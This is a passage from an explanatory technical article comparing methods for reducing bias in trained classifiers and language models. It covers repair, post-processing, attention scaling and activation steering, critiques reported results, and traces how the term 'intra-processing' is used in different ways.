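| Pruning | 0.00, 0.69 | −0.04, 0.56 | −0.09, 0.71 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | −0.03, 0.64 | −0.03, 0.56 | −0.13, 0.70 |
| Random perturbation | −0.04, 0.67 | −0.04, 0.60 | −0.11, 0.71 |
| Reject option classification | −0.05, 0.68 | −0.04, 0.79 | −0.07, 0.65 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | −0.01, 0.57 | −0.09, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.70 |
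| Adversarial in-processing | −0.02, 0.71 | −0.02, 0.55 | −0.13, 0.71 |

On MIMIC-III, where the task is to predict death in hospital, bias gradient descent/ascent almost removed the gap while lowering balanced accuracy by only 0.02. It did about as well for marital status, where the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.01 and balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.75.

A hospital might not want this correction, though. The publicly insured group includes everyone on Medicare, which mostly covers people aged 65 and over, so insurance type partly reflects age. Forcing equal rates of predicted death could hide a real difference in risk, and Marcinkevičs and colleagues warn that statistical parity by age may not be clinically relevant. Equal opportunity makes more sense here. The original gap by that measure was only −0.05, and bias gradient descent/ascent removed it with no loss of balanced accuracy.

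On Adult, the same method removed the gap but lowered balanced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.66. Guessing scores 0.5, so the network lost half its advantage over guessing. Reject option classification reduced the gap to −0.04 and kept a balanced accuracy of 0.79.

The low floor for balanced accuracy allowed some of this loss, and the floor for pruning was even lower, at 0.52. The failure is specific to statistical parity. For equal opportunity on Adult, bias gradient descent/ascent reduced the gap from −0.14 to −0.03 and kept balanced accuracy at 0.82.

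Reject option classification isn't a safe default. On COMPAS, it closed the gap between racial groups, but its balanced accuracy was 0.50 in all 20 divisions, no better than guessing. Bias gradient descent/ascent reduced the gap from 0.19 to 0.04 and lowered balanced accuracy only from 0.65 to 0.64.

On the pneumonia X-rays, only equalized odds post-processing removed the gap between white and Hispanic patients. Results were similar with a ResNet-18, where equalized odds post-processing reduced the gap from −0.14 to −0.01 and bias gradient descent/ascent left a gap of −0.11. But equalized odds post-processing requires each new patient's ethnicity. It can also equalize error rates by making decisions worse for the better-served group, as in the earlier loan example. Marcinkevičs and colleagues don't give the true positive rates for each group, so it is unclear whether the corrected classifier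 detected more pneumonia in Hispanic patients or less in white ones.

### Repairing a network compared with training a fair one

In this study, repairing a trained network worked better than training for fairness from the start, even though the repair used less data and started from the original network. On all six tests of statistical parity, bias gradient descent/ascent had a smaller average gap and a higher balanced accuracy than adversarial in-processing. The largest difference was on Bank Marketing, where the repaired networks had a balanced accuracy of 0.86 and the networks trained from scratch had 0.69.

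This result is encouraging for organisations that can't retrain a model, but the comparison includes only one in-processing method, using a public toolkit's version. Marcinkevičs and colleagues also had more reason to find good settings for their own method.

The averages can make a correction look more reliable than it is, because positive and negative gaps cancel. On Bank Marketing, the original networks had an average equal opportunity difference of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.04 across the 20 divisions. After pruning, the average was 0.00, which Marcinkevičs and colleagues mark as the best result, but the standard deviation rose to 0.07. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the typical gap, ignoring its sign, grew from about 0.03 to 0.06. A bank has only one network, so pruning would probably have made its gap larger.

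### Dependence on the starting network

Savani and colleagues also ran the test with ten random starting points, described earlier for Bank Marketing, on Adult and COMPAS. They found that bias varied about ten times as much as accuracy. The table gives the averages and standard deviations.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.855 ± 0.002 | −0.198 ± 0.011 | −0.082 ± 0.017 |
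| Bank Marketing, age | 0.901 ± 0.002 | 0.047 ± 0.015 | −0.009 ± 0.051 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.669 ± 0.006 | 0.168 ± 0.016 | 0.194 ± 0.027 |

"Ten times" is a rough figure, since the ratio ranges from about 3 for statistical parity on COMPAS to 25 for equal opportunity on Bank Marketing. The practical effect of this variation depends on the size of the average gap. A bank could train ten networks, keep the fairest, and expect a statistical parity difference of about 0.02 instead of 0.05. On Adult, the fairest of ten networks would still have a gap of about −0.18.

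Savani and colleagues argue that the starting point also determines which weights cause the bias, and so how hard the network is to repair. To test this, they made 1,000 random changes to each of ten networks and fitted a linear model to predict the statistical parity difference from the changes. In each network, a small fraction of the weights accounted for most of the bias, and their positions differed between networks.

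The second finding could arise even if the networks work the same way. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks could do the same computation with weights in different positions. Each linear model also estimated the effects of over 10,000 weights from only 1,000 changes, and estimates that rough would probably differ between networks even if the true effects were the same. The experiment does show why an engineer can't find the responsible weights in one network and then edit the same positions in another.

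Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to the starting network explains their poor results on Adult. If so, the cause must be something all the starting networks share, because the failure was too consistent for random variation between networks to explain it. The original gap was −0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the balanced accuracy after bias gradient descent/ascent was 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.01.

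### Large initial gaps

The shared property that Marcinkevičs and colleagues propose is a large initial bias. They tested this on artificial data in which they could strengthen the link between the label and the protected attribute. These are the results of bias gradient descent/ascent on one of the two artificial datasets, for statistical parity:

| Original gap | Gap after | Balanced accuracy |
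|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| −0.13 | −0.03 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| −0.23 | −0.02 | 0.87 → 0.74 |
| −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.87 → 0.66 |
| −0.49 | −0.03 | 0.87 → 0.57 |

Pruning did worse. With an original gap of −0.49, it left a gap of −0.18 and a balanced accuracy of 0.60.

Some of this loss is unavoidable for any method. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 25 percent of one and 75 percent of the other are qualified. A lender who knew exactly who was qualified would have to misjudge a quarter of all applicants to approve the same share of each group, so balanced accuracy could not exceed 0.75. The stronger the link between group and label, the lower this limit. Equal opportunity doesn't impose this limit, and on the same artificial data the method kept a balanced accuracy of at least 0.83 when the target was equal opportunity. However, where the original gap was largest (−0.23),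 the method left a gap of −0.09.

The size of the original gap alone is still a poor predictor of how well bias gradient descent/ascent will work. In MIMIC-III, the statistical parity difference by age was −0.28, nearly as large as the gap on Adult, but the method reduced it to −0.01 while balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.72. The equal opportunity difference started at −0.14 on both Adult and the pneumonia X-rays, but the method worked well on Adult and badly on the X-rays.

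For networks with a large initial bias, Marcinkevičs and colleagues recommend either retraining from scratch with an in-processing method or using post-processing. Their results on the Adult dataset support only post-processing, because adversarial in-processing had a balanced accuracy of 0.55, even lower than that of the repaired networks.

### When the inputs barely reveal the group

A network that doesn't receive the protected attribute can treat two groups differently only through features that differ between them. If those features only weakly distinguish the groups, even a small correction requires large changes to the predictions.

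Suppose an X-ray network can sort patients into two types, and 60 percent of Hispanic patients but only 40 percent of white patients are of the first type. Raising the detection rate by d for the first type raises it by 0.6d for Hispanic patients and 0.4d for white patients, so the gap narrows by only 0.2d. Closing a gap of 0.14 would require a d of 0.70, a change large enough to ruin the predictions for everyone of that type. A method with access to each patient's ethnicity could raise the rate for Hispanic patients by 0.14 without changing white patients' results.

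Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that one possible reason the repair failed on pneumonia is that ethnicity may be harder to detect from an X-ray than sex. They also mention the small validation set and possible errors in the ethnicity records, which rely on patients' own reports. In-processing, which trained the classifier from scratch, used 3,984 images, about four times as many as the repair, and still left a gap of −0.13. This gives some support to the first explanation, because it shows that a shortage of validation images can't be the whole problem.

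The same methods worked when the task was to detect enlarged central chest regions and the protected attribute was sex. With VGG-16, bias gradient descent/ascent reduced the gap from −0.05 to −0.01 and lowered balanced accuracy from 0.77 to 0.76. That test had a smaller initial gap and 3,368 validation images, so it doesn't isolate the effect of how easily a network can detect the group.

### Fair on validation data, unfair on new patients

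The validation set did matter. It contained 930 pneumonia images, and most methods looked very good on it. These are the ResNet-18 results:

| Method | Gap, validation | Gap, new patients | Balanced accuracy, validation | Balanced accuracy, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | −0.13 | −0.14 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Bias gradient descent/ascent | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pruning | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
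| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.00 | −0.14 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Random perturbation | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

If a hospital had tested its network on the same images it used for the repair, it would have concluded that all of these methods had worked.

Part of the problem is measurement error. Marcinkevičs and colleagues' balanced validation set had about 230 pneumonia images from each ethnic group. With a true positive rate near 0.7, the equal opportunity difference has a standard error of about 0.04. Measurement error alone would make the gap on new patients larger in some of the 20 divisions and smaller in others, but the average remained clearly negative.

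The systematic part of the error comes from choosing among versions of the network and fitting their weights. Suppose a repair produces 100 versions, all with a true gap of −0.08. If their measurement errors are independent, the luckiest version will look better than it is by about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.10, so at least one of the 100 will probably appear to have no gap. Choosing the version with the smallest measured gap will select that one. In practice, versions of the same network make similar mistakes on the same images, which weakens this effect. But gradient descent fits the weights to those images, which makes the problem worse.

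Equalized odds post-processing avoided most of this because it has only four probabilities to set. A network with millions of weights can be adjusted in many ways that close the gap on 930 images but not on images of other people.

Tabular data can have the same problem. Savani and colleagues found it difficult to keep the bias below the limit on test data, which they attribute to having too few rows. They report that regularization (techniques that discourage a model from fitting its data too closely) helped. One reviewer asked how large the validation set has to be, and pointed out that a user with a large enough one could train a fair network from scratch instead. Neither team tested different validation set sizes.

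Even measuring the repaired classifier's fairness takes a lot of data. With a true positive rate of 0.7, estimating the equal opportunity difference to within 0.02 requires about 4,000 positive cases in each group. These cases should come from people whose data was not used in the repair.

New patients may also differ from the validation patients in ways that randomly splitting one dataset can't reproduce. Marcinkevičs and colleagues had in mind networks shared between clinical centres, but each of their tests splits a single dataset at random. The tests of *SWiFT* on images from other sources came closer to the conditions of sharing between centres.

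### Correcting the predictions with a second model

Output correction has improved since these comparisons. The fairness adjuster, a correcting model from Eberhard and colleagues, needs no group label at decision time, so intra-processing loses one of its main advantages over output correction.

Eberhard and colleagues also prove that for ordinary linear regression with a convex fairness penalty, the adjuster and in-processing give the same model. Because the errors of a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with its features, any other set of weights has a squared error equal to the original's plus the squared distance between the two models' predictions. Training for accuracy and fairness together means minimizing that distance plus the fairness penalty, and the adjuster minimizes the same sum. Adding the adjuster's weights to the original ones would also give the same model, so intra-processing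 could match both methods in this case.

For classification, they prove only an upper bound on the additional loss. This bound is small when the original model is very accurate, when the two methods make similar adjustments, or when the difference between the adjustments is unrelated to the original model's errors. In their experiments, the bound was close to zero on all three datasets, apparently for the last of these reasons.

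The experiments used boosted trees, with 50 random seeds and five data splits per seed. The fairness figures are the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the other group's, so 1 means the rates are equal.

| Dataset | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: in-processing | Accuracy: adjuster | Fairness: original | Fairness: adjuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.804 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.00 | 1.05 |
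| COMPAS | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.658 | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| German credit | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Two of these tests were not very demanding. In the German data, 70 percent of applicants have good credit, so a model that approves everybody has an accuracy of 0.700 and perfect parity. Both corrected models did slightly worse than that. On Adult, the original model never predicted a high income for a woman. About 76 percent of people in that dataset have low incomes, so the correction erased more than half of the model's accuracy advantage over always predicting "low". COMPAS is the most convincing case because the correction reduced accuracy only a little and the model stayed well above guessing.

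Eberhard and colleagues didn't compare the adjuster with any intra-processing method. A fair comparison would give both methods the same validation data, leave the protected attribute out of the features, and measure the gap on new people.

### When output correction makes the gap wider

The most recent evidence on group thresholds comes from *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026). Narla applied one correction tool to logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees in eight evaluations, covering areas including criminal justice, bar exams, lending, healthcare and education. The evaluations used seven data sources and gave 21 pairs of a model and an evaluation. The gap between groups is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of positive predictions.

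The tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 pairs where it started above 0.2 and widened it in 3 of the 4 pairs where it started below 0.05. On the bar exam data, it removed over 90 percent of the gap for every model. In one of the two evaluations on those data, all three models became about equally fair, but the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.010 for the random forest to 0.159 for the boosted trees.

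Narla found that tiny groups caused four of the five failures in which the original gap was large. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one person has a rate of either 0 or 100 percent, so the prediction for that person could determine the whole measured gap. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the correction narrowed the gap in all four cases.

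The fifth failure was a random forest that predicted students' results. Narla had set the thresholds on the forest's own training data, which it classified with 100 percent accuracy, so its scores on that data were a poor guide to its scores for new students. The correction widened the gap from 0.235 to 0.363. With thresholds set on separate data, the gap fell to 0.007. This is the same mistake as judging a repaired network on its validation data, and it can cause even a correction with very few settings to fail.

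The warning about models that are already nearly fair is less certain. All three increases were small, the largest from 0.009 to 0.031, and there were only four such pairs. The tool also chose new thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy at the same time as it equalized the groups. The largest increase was in agricultural lending, where the boosted trees had predicted default for only about 2 percent of businesses. Afterwards they predicted it for 16 to 19 percent, though only 5 percent actually defaulted. A model that flags almost no businesses can't have a large gap, so the new thresholds may have widened the gap. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require a test with the new thresholds but no fairness constraint.

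The consumer loan results show why a lender should look at each group's rates as well as the gap between groups. Before the correction, the boosted trees flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. The ratio fell to 0.97, but only because the model now predicted default for about 40 percent of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4 percent. The actual default rate was 20 percent. If the lender had refused loans to everyone flagged, low-income borrowers would have been much worse off under the corrected model.

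Narla didn't test intra-processing. Most comparisons that include it come from people developing such methods, and their results can differ sharply. For example, bias gradient descent/ascent was usually the best method in its developers' tests, but it left the gap between skin tones unchanged in tests by Yan and colleagues.

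## Why does the word mean something else for language models?

Savani and colleagues' adversarial fine-tuning was among the first methods called intra-processing, but language model researchers often count it as in-training. A language model is a neural network that processes text, often by estimating which word or piece of a word comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text and then usually fine-tune it for particular tasks, which is probably why Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues count fine-tuning as training in their survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023). They use "intra-processing" only for changes to how a finished model behaves in use.

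### The survey's four stages

| Stage | What it changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | The inputs, meaning training data or prompts | Adding copies of sentences with the genders swapped |
| In-training | The parameters, through training | Fine-tuning with a fairness penalty, pruning |
| Intra-processing | The model's behaviour in use, without further training | Changing how it picks words, rescaling attention, adding debiasing modules |
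| Post-processing | The finished text | Replacing gendered words with neutral ones |

The survey attributes its definition of intra-processing to Savani and colleagues but adds the condition that the method must work "without further training or fine-tuning". Savani and colleagues set no such condition, and one of their three algorithms, adversarial fine-tuning, continues to train the network.

Under this condition, most of the neural network methods described earlier become in-training, including bias gradient descent/ascent, last-layer retraining and *SWiFT*, however few weights they change. The survey lists one method as in-training that freezes more than 99 percent of a model's parameters. Pruning is also in-training, even when it happens after training has finished. Random perturbation would probably still count as intra-processing, because it changes the weights without any training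 steps.

Changing how a language model picks its next word does not change the model's parameters and uses only its output probabilities, so it is post-processing by Savani and colleagues' definitions. The survey calls it intra-processing and keeps "post-processing" for rewriting text that the model has already produced.

At least one software tool has adopted the survey's sense of the word. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a Python package that broadly follows the survey. The package's documentation page *Intra-processing* also defines these methods as needing no further training. The package offers two of them, rescaled attention and debiasing modules.

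### Changing the choice of the next word

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks one. The simplest way to reduce bias at this stage is to forbid offensive words, but Gallegos and colleagues point out that a model can still produce a biased sentence from words that are harmless on their own.

A subtler method, by Schick and others, compares the model's probabilities with those it gives when the prompt also describes the text as biased. The method then lowers the probability, in the real output, of words that the description makes more likely. Suppose a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 70 percent of the time and "he" 30 percent, and adding the description changes these figures to 80 and 20 percent. If the method multiplies the probability of "she" by e^(10Δ), where Δ is the original probability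 minus the new one, then Δ is −0.1 and the probability falls to 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.26, while "he" stays at 0.3. After rescaling so that the two add up to 1, "she" has a probability of about 0.46 and "he" about 0.54.

*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler relative of this method on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The model writes several candidate answers and classifies each one as biased or unbiased, and the procedure returns the first answer classified as unbiased. The paper measures the effect on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In one question, the police stop a speeding car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider, and the model has to say who was driving. The text contains the answer in only half of the questions. In the rest, the correct choice is "can't answer" or something similar.

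The method raised average accuracy on BBQ from 52.1 to 55.4 percent. However, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 50.7 to 41.0 percent, a drop about three times as large as the gain on BBQ.

Changes to decoding can also harm the groups they are meant to protect. Gallegos and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xu and others, which found that methods for reducing toxic language can stop a model from writing in minority dialects such as African American English.

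### Rescaling attention

Attention is the part of a language model that sets how much each word contributes to the representation of every other word. The model calculates a relevance score for each pair of words and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, multiply all the scores in a trained model by one number, β:

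Attention = softmax(βQKᵀ/√d) V

Here QKᵀ/√d contains the relevance scores, softmax is the function that converts them into weights, and V contains the information each word contributes. Suppose three words have relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights for different values of β are:

| β | Word A (score 2) | Word B (score 1) | Word C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
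| 1 (unchanged) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

If word A is "she" and the model has learned a stereotype about women, a β below 1 dilutes the effect of that word. If word A is instead neutral and word B is "she", a β above 1 works better. An earlier method by Attanasio and others always spread attention more widely, so it could make some models less fair.

Zayed and colleagues tried values of β from 0 to 10 and kept the one that gave the fairest results on validation data with less than a 3 percent loss of performance. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, trained to detect sexist or toxic comments in three datasets. The best values were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 for BERT and 4, 9 and 0.5 for RoBERTa, so the right direction depended on both the model and the data.

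Zayed and colleagues measured fairness by swapping the gendered words in template sentences and comparing the rates of positive predictions before and after the swap, with fairness defined as 1 minus the difference. Attention scaling improved fairness by between 0.6 and 2.7 percent, though the smallest gain was no larger than its standard deviation. Retraining on data with gender-swapped copies of sentences did better in two of the six cases, but it requires a full training run. Attention scaling ranked first more often than Savani and colleagues' three algorithms in 36 comparisons that covered other social biases, although Zayed and colleagues had chosen β using gender alone.

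They also tried the method on GPT-Neo, a language model. Attention scaling made the model's continuations of prompts about different social groups less toxic without making the model worse at predicting text. Random perturbation made them more toxic for every group, by up to 8 percent.

Zayed and colleagues use the term intra-processing as Savani and colleagues did, and include adversarial fine-tuning in it. Their own method fits both senses because the matrix Q is the model's input multiplied by trained weights. An engineer could multiply those weights by β once, save the model, and get exactly the same results.

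### Debiasing modules that need training

Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, wanted a correction that users can switch off. A model that sorts job applicants should ignore gender, but a question about pregnancy may require it. They therefore store the correction separately from the model:

corrected model = f(x; θ + δ)

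Here θ stands for the original weights and δ for a list of changes to them, nearly all of which are zero. Leaving δ out restores the original model. Each protected attribute has its own δ, and users can add several δs at once.

The method finds δ by keeping θ fixed and running gradient descent on a loss with three parts. The first keeps the predictions accurate, and the second penalises each nonzero change. The third makes it hard for an adversary to guess the person's group from the model's internal representation, much as in Zhang and colleagues' adversarial method. The module may change at most 1 percent of BERT's weights.

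The table gives results for modules trained on top of a finished model. After the correction, Hauzenberger and colleagues trained a new classifier to predict the attribute from the representation. Its balanced accuracy shows how much information about the attribute remains.

| Data and attribute | Task accuracy | Accuracy at guessing the attribute | Pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 84.1 → 84.5 | 67.2 → 61.6 | 50 |
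| Hate speech in tweets, dialect | 82.0 → 81.3 | 93.0 → 66.0 | 50 |
| Mentions in tweets, gender | 93.5 → 93.7 | 70.4 → 57.0 | 50 |
| Mentions in tweets, age | 93.5 → 93.7 | 53.6 → 31.7 | 20 |

The modules removed a lot of information and barely lowered task accuracy. When Hauzenberger and colleagues added the separately trained gender and age modules together, the guessing accuracy was 57.7 percent for gender and 32.0 percent for age, about the same as with each module alone. Task accuracy was 92.3 percent. In another version, they trained the modules and the main model side by side. This lowered the guessing accuracy for gender in biographies to 53.7 percent but left it at 75.4 percent for dialect.

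These figures measure how well a model hides someone's group, not whether it treats the groups equally. Removing only some of the information about group guarantees little about the gap in predictions, and even removing all of it would ensure only statistical parity, not equal true positive rates.

The modules also fit badly into a category that excludes further training, because developers must train each one with gradient descent before adding it. In FairLangProc, the code example for debiasing modules includes a training command, while the one for attention scaling only evaluates the adjusted model.

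Adding a finished δ to θ also gives the same network as fine-tuning those few weights directly, which the survey classes as in-training. With δ, the engineer stores the changes in a separate file and can remove them later. Storing them separately is useful, but it doesn't affect the model's predictions while the module is in place.

### Editing a model's activations

Much of the recent work changes activations, the numbers that a network computes for a particular input. At each layer, a word's activations form a long list of numbers, called a vector. Researchers look for a direction in the space of these vectors that corresponds to a bias, usually by running the model on pairs of contrasting texts and comparing the activations. They can then steer the model by shifting its activations along that direction as it runs.

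Suppose a word has the activations (3, 4) and the bias direction is (1, 0). There are several possible edits:

- Adding a fixed vector, such as −2 times the direction, gives (1, 4).
- Removing the component along the direction gives (0, 4).
- Setting that component to a target value, such as a neutral average of 2, gives (2, 4). Researchers call this affine editing.

Adding a fixed vector has the same effect as adding constants to one layer of the network. This kind of steering therefore fits both the survey's definition and Savani and colleagues' definition, which allows additions to the weights.

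One reason to edit activations is that a model with fair outputs may still contain biased associations. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave language models pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. The decisions showed no bias, but the models' layers retained and amplified the racial information, and reinjecting it could reverse decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), which discusses affine editing, found that adding realistic details to hiring tests, such as a description of the company's culture, brought back race and gender bias of up to 12 percent in models that had seemed fair in simpler tests.

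Siddique and colleagues made the most direct comparison of steering with other corrections. For each of eight attributes, they calculated a direction from 300 pairs of BBQ answers and added it to one layer of Mistral 7B. The table gives averages over the attributes in each test. CLEAR-Bias uses prompts designed to provoke stereotyped answers, and StereoSet measures whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. Higher scores are better in every column.

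| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52.1 | 68.5 | 70.6 | 50.7 |
| Instruction to be fair in the prompt | 61.1 | 73.7 | 67.3 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias (choosing among candidate answers) | 55.4 | 70.1 | – | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 27.3 |
| Steering | 65.0 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 46.8 |

Steering gave the best results on two of the three bias tests and did the least damage to general knowledge. On BBQ questions about religion, however, it reached 58.0 percent, behind Self-Debias at 62.0 and the prompt at 65.7, although the abstract says that steering beat both in all cases. Its average gain on StereoSet was only one point.

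The competing methods may also have been weaker than necessary. MMLU questions have four options, so the fine-tuned model's 27.3 percent is barely better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Siddique and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the BBQ training data, and gentler fine-tuning might have done much better. The prompt's effect on MMLU is suspiciously large for one added sentence, and may be partly due to answers in the wrong format.

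Steering has had more modest success with dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models that tend to switch to Standard American English when continuing text written in African American English. Steering reduced this preference, measured by the models' log-probabilities, by 7 to 21 percent, compared with 3 to 10 percent for a light form of fine-tuning. Steering did no detectable damage to unrelated abilities, but the steered models still matched the dialect of the text in only 50 to 66 percent of cases.

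Steering can also produce nonsense. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives an example with the prompt "Women are not suitable for". Without steering, the model continued the prompt with a remark about sexual harassment. With steering, it continued with "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be. Since 1998". The paper presents this as a success, but if such an answer gets a good bias score, the score mostly measures the absence of a recognisable stereotype.

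### Lower bias scores from fewer answers

Steering can improve a model's BBQ score simply by making it answer "unknown" more often. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show why. For questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, the benchmark's bias score is

score = c × (2p − 1)

where c is the share of questions for which the model names a person or group instead of choosing "unknown", and p is the share of those answers that match the stereotype. If a model names someone in 90 percent of cases and follows the stereotype in 70 percent of those, its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it then names someone only half as often, the score falls to 0.18 even though p hasn't changed. A model that always answers "unknown" scores 0, just as a lender who rejects everybody has no gap in approval rates.

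Questions whose text does contain the answer have a separate score, 2p − 1, which leaves out "unknown" answers. Li and colleagues steered the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 28,824 BBQ questions in 11 categories. The first score fell in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average. The second fell in eight, and its average over all 11 fell by 0.020.

Even the count of eight decreases overstates the improvement, because a score below zero means a bias against the stereotype. For questions that combine race and social class, for example, the score went from −0.005 to −0.072, which counts as a decrease but is further from neutral. The second score moved closer to zero in four categories, moved further away in six and stayed at the same distance in one.

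The steered model also stopped answering some questions it should have answered. In a test of 1,500 questions whose text contained the answer, steering switched 20.8 percent of the responses to "unknown". For religion, it switched 83.2 percent, and accuracy fell from 0.484 to 0.084.

This was an unusually bad case. In 17 percent of the 99 combinations of model and settings, changes in the answer rate accounted for more than half of the apparent improvement, and the median share across all 99 was 4 percent. With Llama-3.2-3B, steering hardly changed the answer rate but lowered the second score in all six categories tested. An engineer can't tell from the method alone which outcome to expect, and so needs to measure the answer rate for each model.

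The strength of the edit probably explains some of the damage. Li and colleagues subtract α times the activations' component along the bias direction. Setting α = 1 removes the component, but their main tests use α = 8, which reverses it and makes it seven times as large. In the earlier example, the activations (3, 4) would become (−21, 4), far from anything the model normally produces.

The direction matters too. The usual one, the average difference between activations for stereotyped and other answers, was almost at right angles to the direction that most affects the model's preference between those answers. Li and colleagues therefore calculate a direction from gradients. They take the gradient of the non-stereotyped answer's score, subtract the gradient of the stereotyped answer's score, and remove the part that would also change the score for "unknown". These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B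 with α = 8, on question templates that played no part in choosing the directions:

| | No steering | Usual direction | Gradient direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of "unknown" answers | – | +0.071 | −0.005 |
| Change due to the model's preference | – | −0.004 | −0.016 |
| Accuracy when the text contains the answer | 0.483 | 0.458 | 0.493 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.545 | 0.425 | 0.538 |
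| Perplexity (lower is better) | 11.6 | 101.3 | 12.8 |

The gradient direction reduced the stereotyped preference four times as much and did far less damage. The improvement seems to come from using gradients at all, since results were similar without the last step, which protects the "unknown" score. On Llama-3.2-3B, where the answer rate had not been much of a problem, the gradient direction made the preference slightly more stereotyped.

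On Qwen's answers to questions about age, a one-line instruction in the prompt reduced the stereotyped preference more than any steering method in the same comparison. That comparison did not include the gradient direction.

Li and colleagues' findings also raise doubts about Siddique and colleagues' BBQ results, which combine both types of question. A model that always chose "can't answer" would score about 50 percent, so that alone can't explain the steered model's 65.0 percent. But choosing that answer more often could account for some of the gain, and separate figures for the two types of question would show how much. Both studies used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, so the side effects in the much larger leading commercial models are unknown.

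### "Intra-model" debiasing

A third use of the prefix "intra-" again includes fine-tuning. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) follow a 2024 survey by Guo and others in dividing corrections into pre-model, intra-model and post-model. Their intra-model methods all fine-tune the whole model. One adds a debiasing loss, a term in the training objective that penalises stereotyped associations. Gallegos and colleagues would call this in-training, while Savani and colleagues would call it intra-processing because it starts from a trained model.

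Trhlik and colleagues tested whether small, cheap models respond to such corrections in the same way as BERT. Their BabyLMs learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. The debiasing loss reduced bias the most but caused the largest drop in performance. Fine-tuning on text with gendered words swapped reduced bias with a smaller drop in performance. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during fine-tuning, had a weaker effect.

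The changes in bias and performance in one BabyLM closely matched those in BERT, with a correlation of 0.98. That figure comes from only about eight variants of the methods, so it could easily be too high. If the match holds up, researchers could use about 30 hours of processor time instead of 500 to test corrections that require training from scratch.

The three vocabularies also differ on how to classify projections that remove a direction from a model's internal representations. Gallegos and colleagues list them under pre-processing, although their definition of intra-processing would also cover a projection that changes a finished model's activations in use. Trhlik and colleagues call the technique post-model, because it adjusts a finished model's representations. Under Savani and colleagues' definition, it is intra-processing if the engineer builds the projection into the network. Someone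 searching the literature for this technique would have to look under all three headings.

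## Where do fairness taxonomies draw the lines?

Terminology is also inconsistent in research on ordinary classifiers, and was so before the term "intra-processing" existed. Most taxonomies sort methods into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, but researchers use "post-processing" in two senses. Some mean any change made after training, including changes to the model, and others mean only a correction to the outputs.

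### How post-processing lost the model

Bellamy and colleagues credit the three stages in their toolkit to *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2017), a guide for working data scientists. That guide takes the stages' names from *Algorithmic Bias* (Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo, 2016), a tutorial at the KDD data mining conference.

Hajian's doctoral thesis, *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013), came three years before the tutorial and counts four strategies instead of three. It separates changing a model after training from correcting its predictions when someone uses it. Its examples of changing the model include Calders and Verwer's edits to naive Bayes probabilities and Kamiran and colleagues' relabelled decision-tree leaves. Hajian also mentions a method by Pedreschi and others for classifiers made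 of if-then rules. The method alters each rule's confidence, which is the share of matching records for which the rule is right. These ways of changing the model are all intra-processing, a term Savani and colleagues introduced seven years later.

*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) has only one category for work done after training, "model postprocessing". It means producing an ordinary model and then modifying it, for instance by relabelling some leaves of a decision tree.

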